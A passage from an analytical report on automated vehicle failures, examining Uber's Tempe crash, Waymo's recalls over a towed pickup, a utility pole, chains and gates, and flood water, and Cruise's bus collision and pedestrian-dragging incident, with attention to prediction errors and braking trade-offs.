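The software also had no goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking. This explanation conflates two problems, since a missing goal explains a wrong forecast but does not obviously explain a wrong label. Elsewhere in the report, NTSB states that the system could identify pedestrians and might predict a crossing from a person's observed velocity if it continuously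 labelled that person a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, also mentions the system's failure to predict the goal of a crossing cyclist, so even a stable "bicycle" label might not have produced the right forecast.

A steady, correct label from the start might well have saved Herzberg, so the classifier's errors mattered. Whether the predictor also failed depends on what it was designed to do. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) describes machine-learning components that predicted trajectories as well as classifying objects. If the predictor's task was to forecast from the current label and goal, it may have done so properly with the inputs it received. The rule that withheld the earlier positions was a design decision, and testing the classifier alone would not have exposed its effect.

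In Madala and Do's terms, Herzberg's crossing was mostly an unknown known for the vehicle. The sensors recorded her positions for over four seconds as she crossed the road, but the software's rules kept it from combining them to predict her path.

Uber knew about jaywalking and trained its operators to deal with it. Operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But nobody had made jaywalking a goal that the software could assign.

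#### One second without braking

The car had room to stop for much of the timeline. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, and it passed the 42-metre mark about 0.4 seconds later. A correct forecast before then would have been early enough for the car to stop.

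The software forecast a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, when only about 22 metres remained. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring harder or more abrupt braking than its limits allowed. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

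The operator received no alert when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would make the impact less severe. In Tempe, it sounded the alert and began slowing the car gradually a fifth of a second before impact.

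The pause probably affected the impact speed less than its name suggests. If the car had started braking immediately but kept to its braking limits, a rough calculation gives an impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. With the jerk limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The car lost most of its time earlier, while its forecasts were wrong.

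Volvo's own automatic emergency braking in the XC90 could detect pedestrians and might have made up for the late forecast. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The emergency brake came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided a collision in 17 of the simulations, partly because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph. But Uber's installation switched Volvo's system off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no means of prioritizing commands from two systems.

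That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

#### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions even when the object's label changed. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the limit on jerk from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

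Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so this is little evidence about how often the car would have braked needlessly at the old speed.

The company also ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. It reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, forecast that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but because the label was correct this time, it does not show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough if the labels had kept switching.

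### Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, two cars from the driverless taxi service Waymo hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight in the shared center turn lane, and the pickup was angled behind it, sticking out into the travel lane on the right.

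The first Waymo car approached from behind in that travel lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup, which still occupied parts of more than one lane. Both cars were travelling in the same direction as the pickup at a similar speed, and neither collision caused an injury. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company's public account, adds that neither car was carrying riders.

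A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the vehicle that pulls it. This pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and to one side of its path because the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned sharply. (On a pickup that faces backwards, these would be the front wheels.) Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of this "persistent orientation mismatch".

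Waymo does not describe the path the software predicted. It probably took the pickup out of the travel lane, since the car would likely have slowed down or moved over if the software had predicted that the pickup would keep blocking part of the lane. The software may have predicted that the pickup would fall into line behind the tow truck. That prediction would nearly always be correct, because a trailer at an angle on a bend straightens out after a few seconds. Or the software may have inferred the pickup's direction of travel from the way its body pointed. Waymo's description fits either explanation.

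Under either explanation, the pickup's movement continuously contradicted the forecast. The pickup made no sudden manoeuvre and held much the same position from the first collision to the second. A car following it had at least some opportunity to record that it was neither straightening out nor leaving the lane. Waymo does not say how long either car tracked the pickup, so it is impossible to calculate how much warning there was.

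The explanation for the first collision largely covers the second. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Two cars that run the same software and approach the same badly towed truck from the same side will tend to predict the same motion, whereas two human drivers will differ in experience and caution, and one of them may well keep clear. Waymo's documents do not mention any warning from the first car to the second.

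A single unusual truck can cause a cluster of collisions. It can spend a long time on the road and meet several cars from one fleet, and if it misleads one of them, it is likely to mislead the next. Waymo's statement that such an arrangement of vehicles is exceptionally rare is plausible, but the possibility of clusters makes it less reassuring.

Waymo began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and had updated every affected vehicle by 12 January 2024. It has not said what the update changed. The engineers may have improved the recognition of towed vehicles, changed how the software predicts their motion, or made it discard a wrong prediction sooner. On the recall form, Waymo marked the cause of the defect "not reported". The description places the error in prediction but does not show whether a learned component or a hand-written rule produced it.

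### San Francisco, March 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, gave a clearer account of its own prediction error. On 23 March 2023, one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's filing with California placed the collision on Haight Street in San Francisco (Claims Journal, 2023).

The bus had pulled out of a stop into the lane ahead of the car. The car's sensors detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section completely hid the front one. The bus then slowed down. The car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph, which damaged the car's front fender but injured nobody.

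The software had classified the bus correctly. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car had identified the bus as able to bend, and so predicted its motion as that of two connected sections, with the rear following the path of the front. This is a sensible way to represent an articulated bus, because its front and rear point in different directions when it turns a corner, and the movement of the front is a good guide to where the rear will go.

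When the front section of the articulated bus disappeared from view, the software kept predicting that it was moving forward and derived the rear section's motion from that prediction. The car responded to the movement predicted for the front, even though the rear section was directly ahead and slowing down. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) confirms that the software could predict that the rear would keep moving even while the bus was decelerating.

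Because the two sections of the bus are joined, the front must be slowing if the rear is. The car could therefore have used the visible rear section to correct its forecast for the hidden front one. According to Cruise's description, it only used the front to predict the rear, which makes the bus's braking another unknown known of the vehicle.

It was reasonable to keep forecasting the front section's motion after it disappeared from view, because a tracker that deleted every pedestrian who walked behind a parked van would be dangerous. It is harder to decide how much weight to give such a forecast once nothing confirms it, particularly when a visible object attached to the hidden one is behaving differently.

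Cruise lists three conditions for the error. The car had to detect both sections of the bus at first, the rear section then had to block the car's view of the front one completely, and within a few seconds the bus had to slow down close to the car. The company's cars encountered articulated buses every day without a similar collision. Cruise reports that its simulations seldom reproduced the collision, even under very similar conditions.

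Cruise adds that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. This record is weak evidence of the new software's safety, because Cruise traced the error to a release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Any miles the fleet drove on earlier software are not evidence of how often the new software would fail.

The date also shows that an update can introduce a vehicle-level unknown. Cruise does not explain what the January release changed. The release may have introduced the connected model of the bus or altered an existing one. A simpler program that treated the back of the bus as a separate object would have tracked its slowing directly and might have braked in time. It would probably have predicted the bus's turns less well.

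Cruise installed a fix on 25 March, two days after the collision, and submitted its recall report on 3 April. The recall covered 300 units of the driving system. Cruise says the error did not recur in its tests, but it does not describe how the new software weighs the predicted position of a bus's front section against the observed position of its rear.

### When the expected motion outweighs the observed motion

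In all three cases, the software based the motion it expected on the type of object, and the motion the sensors recorded did not correct that expectation in time. In Tempe the software kept discarding the recorded motion. In San Francisco it had a current view of the bus's rear section but gave priority to a prediction about the front. The Phoenix documents show only that the expectation was wrong and that it continued to conflict with the pickup's recorded motion.

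More accurate labels would therefore solve only part of the problem. Uber's software mislabelled Herzberg, but Cruise's software identified the bus correctly and then predicted its motion wrongly from that label. An ADS can also misjudge why a vehicle has stopped because of the vehicle's type, as happened with school buses.

Some forecasts are wrong because another vehicle suddenly changes path. *Savvy* (2024) lists a 2022 crash in San Francisco in which a Cruise car turned left in front of an oncoming Toyota Prius and braked hard. NHTSA found that the software could predict another vehicle's path incorrectly or react too little to a sudden change of path. Cruise also cited the oncoming car's sudden change of direction. No forecast can anticipate every such change. Herzberg, by contrast, was crossing the road throughout the timeline, the pickup kept its angle for minutes, and Cruise itself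 called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

Giving more weight to observed motion would have helped in Tempe and San Francisco, but it would also cause unnecessary braking. Measured positions are noisy, so a vehicle that reacted to every apparent sideways movement would brake for wobbling cyclists and for parked cars whose outlines shift slightly between lidar scans. Uber introduced action suppression because it feared false alarms.

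A vehicle could instead check its forecasts against what happens next. Suppose it predicts that a bus will continue at a steady speed, but the bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared. After half a second the bus is 25 centimetres behind its predicted position, which could still be measurement error. After one second it is a metre behind, and the forecast is clearly failing. Without identifying the cause, the software can treat the bus's motion as uncertain, which makes it a known unknown, and start to slow the vehicle down.

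This check would have worked best for the Phoenix pickup, provided that the cars tracked it for long enough, because the pickup's position would have repeatedly contradicted the forecast. For the bus, a second's delay might have used up much of the time available for braking. In Tempe the check would not have worked under Uber's original rules, because the software has to match the object it now labels a bicycle to the one it labelled a vehicle a second ago to detect that a forecast has failed.

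## Obstacles seen but judged passable: flood water, a pole, chains and gates

Once a vehicle has located a stationary obstacle, such as a flooded dip, a utility pole or a chain across a driveway, it has little to predict and mainly has to decide whether it can safely drive through or past the obstacle. Waymo has filed three recall reports about cars that got this decision wrong. In at least one case, the car had detected the hazard and registered that it might be impassable.

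### San Antonio, April 2026

On 20 April 2026, when 4.42 inches of rain fell at San Antonio's airport (FOX Weather, *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*), an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away. *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (Pope, 2026) reports that a crew recovered it from Salado Creek days later.

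According to Waymo, the defect is that on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to drive through. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

The phrase "proceeded at reduced speed" seems to describe a decision to continue more than a failure to stop in time. The software may have classified the water as shallow enough to cross slowly, or it may have rated stopping in a fast lane as more dangerous. The second explanation would explain why the defect is limited to higher-speed roads, where a stopped car is more likely to cause a rear-end crash. Late detection is still possible, because flat water is hard to see from a distance and a car braking from 40 mph at 3 metres per second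 squared needs about 53 metres to stop.

Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many doubtful obstacles, because potholes and debris do less damage at lower speeds. It helps much less in deep water. If little water leaks in, a two-tonne car that covers eight square metres begins to float when the water is about 25 centimetres above its underside, whether it is travelling at 5 mph or 40. A slower car also spends longer in the current.

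The depth of flood water is hard to measure from a vehicle. A camera records the surface and its reflections, and still water can deflect a lidar's pulses away from the sensor. Standing water is level, so a vehicle with a map of road heights could in principle work out the depth. If the water's edge is half a metre higher than the bottom of the dip, the water at the bottom is half a metre deep. Waymo does not say whether its cars attempt anything like this.

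The San Antonio case fits awkwardly into Madala and Do's scheme. The car detected that the water might be impassable, which makes the flood a known unknown. This class is supposedly benign because the vehicle can stop or ask for help, but the car only slowed down, and the recall report mentions no request for remote assistance. Detecting uncertainty protects people only if the planner gives it enough weight.

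### Keeping the cars away from water

On the day of the flood, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. In effect, this narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD). The recall report describes no change in how a car responds once it reaches the water, although some press reports called the restrictions a software fix.

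A narrower ODD is useful as an emergency measure because Waymo could apply it within hours, before its engineers had worked out how to correct the software. In SOTIF terms, it makes a known hazardous scenario rarer but doesn't make the vehicle better at handling it. After its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo likewise restricted freeway driving while it developed a software update (NHTSA, 2026).

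The restriction works only if someone can tell in time that the excluded conditions are coming. On 20 May 2026, a month after the San Antonio flood, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo car got stuck on North Avenue at about 6 p.m., and the water rose almost to the top of its wheel wells, according to WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in metro Atlanta after ride gets stuck* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers took effect.

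What the Atlanta car did is less clear. Waymo told WSB-TV that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", while Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that it drove into the water and got stuck. The two accounts may describe the same event, since rising water can surround a car that stops at its edge.

Rachel Knudsen, a passenger in another Waymo taxi, said that her car got past one pool but did not slow as much as she expected before it hit a second, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. She also told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). If so, the fallback relied on the same judgement as ordinary driving, because the car still had to judge whether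 the place it chose to stop was safe.

The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. No weather alert would keep a car away from a burst main, so the car's safety would depend on the flood response that the recall report describes as defective.

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta for about a week and paused it in Austin, Dallas and Houston because of forecast storms. In San Antonio, it stopped carrying passengers after the April flood and resumed in September, after making its weather alerts respond faster and improving the software's ability to detect flood water and adjust its route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

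These updates may not fully fix the problem. According to Waymo, the San Antonio car had detected the water, so better detection would help mainly by giving the planner earlier or more exact information. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether a car on a fast road will now stop when it detects an impassable lane. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). No such report appears to have become public by early December 2026.

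On 18 November 2026, San Francisco's city centre received 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five stopped in flooded streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that one of them occupied the lane with the shallowest water and blocked traffic that could otherwise have used it. A passenger whose car stopped at another flooded junction said Waymo's staff needed half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

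Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as apparently "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If they were unwilling, they may have made the opposite error to the one in San Antonio. It is unclear from the reports whether the cars were unable or unwilling, or whether the updates earlier in the year had made them more cautious. Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before more storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

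### Phoenix, May 2024

A utility pole is clearly impassable, whereas the flooded road was a doubtful case. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix drove into a wooden pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. According to The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* (2024), the alley's poles stood at street level inside yellow lines, with no kerb in front of them.

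Waymo recalled the software and map in all 672 affected vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it lists four conditions that had to coincide for a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no "hard road edge" between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
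- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, explain how the software calculates it or say why the pole scored low. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Such a score lets a vehicle drive through drifting leaves or over a flattened cardboard box without having to recognise every type of litter. It also means that the software can detect an object and still barely change the vehicle's path in response.

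A hard road edge is presumably a boundary, such as a kerb, that the car will not cross. Most utility poles stand behind one, so on an ordinary street the map would keep the car away from a pole even if the perception system gave the pole a low score. In the alley, the map lacked the hard road edge that Waymo's own specifications required near such objects, so the car had only the low score to rely on.

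Philip Koopman, in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suspects that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without difficulty, and that it crashed because it was pulling over and there was a pole in a supposedly clear area. He asks how a low damage score for utility poles could have got through peer review, simulation and road tests. The four conditions may explain part of this. In a test drive on a street with kerbs, the map would hide the error. In an alley, a rubbish bin beside the pole could also hide it, because in steering around the bin the car would happen to miss the pole.

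This helps to explain why road tests missed the error, but a direct test of the scores might have found it. Engineers could have shown the perception system a thousand poles and checked the score it gave each one. Testing only whether the system detected poles would have missed the error, because it could detect every pole and still score them all too low. If a learned component produced the score and its task was to estimate damage, its output for the pole was wrong, and a correct estimate would probably have prevented the crash.

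Waymo had updated the software in every affected car by 3 June and the maps by 6 June, sixteen days after the crash. The map update protects cars near poles that Waymo has mapped correctly, and the software update should also help near poles that are newly installed or mapped incorrectly.

### Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024

Waymo took much longer to address collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 13 May 2024, after reports of incidents including collisions with gates and chains. Ten days later it sent Waymo a request for information that cited seven such collisions between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Waymo told the regulator about nine more between 28 February and 11 December 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) includes all sixteen, none of which caused an injury.

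Waymo attributes the sixteen collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. These are different weaknesses, and the report does not identify which collisions resulted from which.

The sensors may well have detected some of the chains poorly. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between them for much of its length. The few echoes that come back appear above an apparently open road, much as echoes from rain or a falling leaf would. Software that discards isolated points to avoid false alarms could also discard the chain.

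A gate is usually larger and easier to detect, but it may be locked or may open as a car approaches, and even an open gate has posts and bars beside the lane. A vehicle can therefore identify a gate correctly and still misjudge whether the way is clear. The report gives no details of individual collisions that would show whether this happened.

Waymo says it had already identified barriers of this kind as an area for improvement and was working on updates when NHTSA began its examination. In the terms of ISO 21448, the scenario was known and hazardous, but the cars kept hitting chains and gates because Waymo had not yet fixed the software.

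Waymo released the software update addressing these collisions on 7 November 2024 and finished installing it across the fleet on 26 December. The last reported collision happened between these dates, and Waymo does not state which version that car was running. The company says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figure. The recall came in May 2025 and covered 1,212 vehicles, all of which had received the update more than four months earlier.

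### Why a vehicle has to drive through some things

A simple calculation shows how a vehicle can detect an obstacle with near certainty and still drive into it. Let *q* be the probability that the object is really there, *H* the harm from driving into it, and *C* the cost of avoiding it, including the risk that a sudden stop creates for the traffic behind. The vehicle should avoid the object when

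*q* × *H* > *C*

The recall reports do not describe Waymo's software in these terms, and the values in the table are invented. The values are based on an assumed penalty of 10 units for stopping and 5,000 for driving into water too deep for the car.

| Object | *q* | *H* | *q* × *H* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 0.99 | 1 | About 1 | Drive on |
| Utility pole, correct damage score | 0.99 | 1,000 | 990 | Avoid |
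| Utility pole, same score as the bag | 0.99 | 1 | About 1 | Drive on |
| Water with a 1% chance of being too deep | 0.99 | 50 | About 50 | Stop |
| Water with a 0.1% chance of being too deep | 0.99 | 5 | About 5 | Drive on |

A better detector raises *q*, but in these examples *q* is already 0.99, and raising it to 0.999 changes none of the decisions. For the pole, the error is in *H*. For water, the decision depends on whether the chance that it is too deep is 1% or 0.1%, and a camera image of a brown, rippled surface may give little basis for distinguishing the two.

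A higher penalty for stopping can also reverse the decision. If a faster road raises *C* from 10 to 60, the vehicle drives in despite a 1% chance that the water is too deep, even though its information about the water hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened in San Antonio, but that is a guess because Waymo hasn't stated the cause.

Setting *C* to zero would not make a vehicle safe, because it would brake for every puddle, bag and plume of steam from a manhole. At 40 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 27 metres before braking, so an unexpected stop leaves a close follower very little room. Uber's pause before emergency braking and the rule that puts cameras ahead of lidar were both meant to avoid such needless reactions.

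Needless stops also add up over a fleet. Waymo told FOX Weather that it provides more than half a million trips a week, so if a stricter rule caused one extra stop in every hundred trips, there would be over 5,000 extra stops a week. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency responders in an earthquake, flood or fire. After its cars stopped too readily during a power cut in December 2025, Waymo announced in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it was updating them to navigate such outages "more decisively".

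If companies only move the threshold between the two errors, they reduce one and increase the other. To reduce both, the vehicle needs better information about what the obstacle would do to it. It could slow down early enough to observe for longer, take another road before reaching the water, or ask remote assistance. Human help can be slow when a storm stops several cars at once, as the half-hour delay in San Francisco showed.

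Other traffic is also evidence of whether water is passable, though not always reliable evidence. In early May 2026, a Waymo car stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. A vehicle that inferred from this that the water was shallow would have been right. But on North Avenue in Atlanta, a human driver got stuck in the flood beside the Waymo car and had to climb out through her window.

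## A pedestrian under the car taken for a side impact: Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco misread its own collision with a pedestrian, whereas the earlier cases involved flood water, poles and chains outside the vehicle. The car ran over the pedestrian, whom another car had just hit, and stopped. Its software had recorded the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over, so the car drove on for 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

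Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel attached Exponent's review to its own report on Cruise's conduct, and Cruise (2024) filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission. The review gives exact times and speeds but has many redactions. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet-law centre, describes Exponent as known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) relies on the two documents for the facts of the crash, combines their timelines and draws safety lessons from them. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light.

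### From the green light to the impact

At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the outermost lane, with a human-driven Nissan beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. On the far side of the junction, a woman began to cross from right to left against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The speed limit was 25 mph. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

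| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic beyond it |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | | The Cruise car's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
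| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and a swerve to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car moves off to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | | Traction control responds to a spinning wheel |
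| 5.8 | | A mismatch in wheel rotation makes the software stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to its final stop |

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane. A learned predictor had correctly forecast that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that the extra speed left the car less time to react when she came back into its lane.

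Almost two seconds before the first collision, the software had also forecast paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with the Nissan hitting her. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, but not whether the two might conflict with each other. Checking every pair takes more computation. With 30 road users in view, there are 30 paths to compare with the car's own, but 435 pairs of road users to check. Checking only the nearest five road users would reduce that to ten pairs.

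Koopman (2024) reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise's staff initially called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". He responds that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. Even if engineers cannot predict where the person will land, they can program a vehicle to slow down when a collision beside it looks likely.

The Nissan hit the woman and carried her on its bonnet and then its roof, and the Cruise car's software detected her only now and then. The Cruise car braked because it detected occupied space ahead, which Cruise had programmed it to treat as a possible pedestrian. This was a safer rule than Uber's in Tempe, where the software treated unknown objects as stationary. But the brake command came so late that the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her. Cruise's statement in the recall report that the car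 "braked aggressively" is true mainly of its braking after the impact.

Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her completely only if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, and no real system reacts instantly. Exponent also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but this is hard to reconcile with the recorded speeds. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the point where it later struck her. If it had started braking half a second later, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in about 19 metres. A redacted passage may explain the difference.

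### How the software chose the wrong kind of collision

After a collision, a part of the software called the Collision Detection Subsystem determined whether a Cruise car stayed where it was or pulled over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), this depended on factors such as who else was involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity.

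Exponent describes the process in enough detail to locate the error. The subsystem registers a probable collision when its combined sensor data exceed a threshold. It then sorts the other party into one of two groups, either motor vehicles and other large objects or vulnerable road users (people outside vehicles). Anything the software has not identified as a motor vehicle or large object goes into the second group. The subsystem uses the other party's tracked position immediately before contact to decide whether the impact was to the front, the rear or one of the sides.

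On 2 October the car's front bumper hit the woman, and the software registered the collision but got its location wrong. She was so close to the front of the car that the lidars used for tracking could detect only her raised leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. Without consistent detections, the tracking data did not match her real position, and the subsystem placed her at the side of the car and therefore recorded a side impact.

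(There is some doubt about her position. Exponent describes her as landing face down in the lane, while Koopman, citing what remote staff saw on video, describes her as at least partly on the Cruise car's bonnet before it ran over her.)

Recognising her as a pedestrian after the impact would not by itself have changed the response, because the subsystem treats an unclassified object the same way as a pedestrian. The error was in her estimated position. In Tempe, by contrast, changes of label had made the software discard the woman's earlier positions.

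Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman therefore treats it as a case of functional insufficiency, the kind of weakness that SOTIF covers. The collision subsystem followed its rules, but those rules relied on tracking when it was least reliable, because a person in contact with the front of a car is likely to be partly hidden from the car's sensors.

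### Stopping in place or pulling over

Pulling over is reasonable after many minor side impacts. Suppose a passing van scrapes a robotaxi's door and drives on, and nothing is in front of the robotaxi or underneath it. If the robotaxi stays in a traffic lane, another driver may hit it, or it may block an ambulance. Moving a short distance to the kerb reduces both risks.

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the vehicle is trying to reach. Koopman notes that the term overstates the safety involved, because the technical definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the safest possible action. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about Cruise's cars blocking roads or disrupting their work. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to such criticism, although the published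 documents do not confirm this.

Pulling over after a collision makes sense only if the other party is clear of the vehicle. If someone is underneath, stopping in the lane leaves them at some risk from traffic, but moving the car injures them further at once. The woman's body resisted the car's motion enough to make a wheel spin, and the car stopped with its left rear tyre on her legs.

Pulling over would have been a doubtful response even to a real side impact, because a pedestrian or cyclist who hits the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheel. The subsystem had already classified the other party as a vulnerable road user and still made the car pull over. Locating the impact correctly would have prevented the dragging in this crash, but it would not have made the rule for side impacts safe.

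A rough calculation shows how cautious that rule should be. Suppose waiting in the lane for a minute does 1 unit of harm and driving with a person trapped underneath does 10,000. Moving is then worthwhile only if the probability that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. Both harm values are invented, but after a collision with a probable pedestrian whose position is uncertain, an estimate that low would be hard to justify.

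The software's response to a side impact was an "outermost lane stop", and the car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. In SOTIF terms, this is a multiple-point functional insufficiency, because the misread collision and the mislabelled map together caused the harm.

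### Evidence that she was under the car

The car's sensors recorded several signs of where the woman was. The wide-angle left side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. About a quarter of a second after the bumper hit her, the left front wheel ran over her, which activated the anti-lock brakes. When the car tried to pull over, her body held it back, a wheel spun, and traction control intervened. The car had also tracked her, with interruptions, from 38 seconds before the impact until she was just in front of the bumper.

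The design gave each of these signs to a part of the car with a different task. The collision subsystem used the pedestrian's tracked position before contact to decide where the impact had occurred, so the legs that appeared in the camera afterwards did not affect its decision. The anti-lock brakes and traction control responded to the wheels by managing grip, as they are designed to do. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The published documents describe no component that combined the signs to estimate whether someone was under the car.

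The car eventually stopped because its monitoring software made another misreading. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the difference as a malfunction. It put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, which required the car to stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). He adds that Exponent calls this response an "immediate stop" although Cruise's own definition describes a gradual one, and the car took another three seconds to come to rest.

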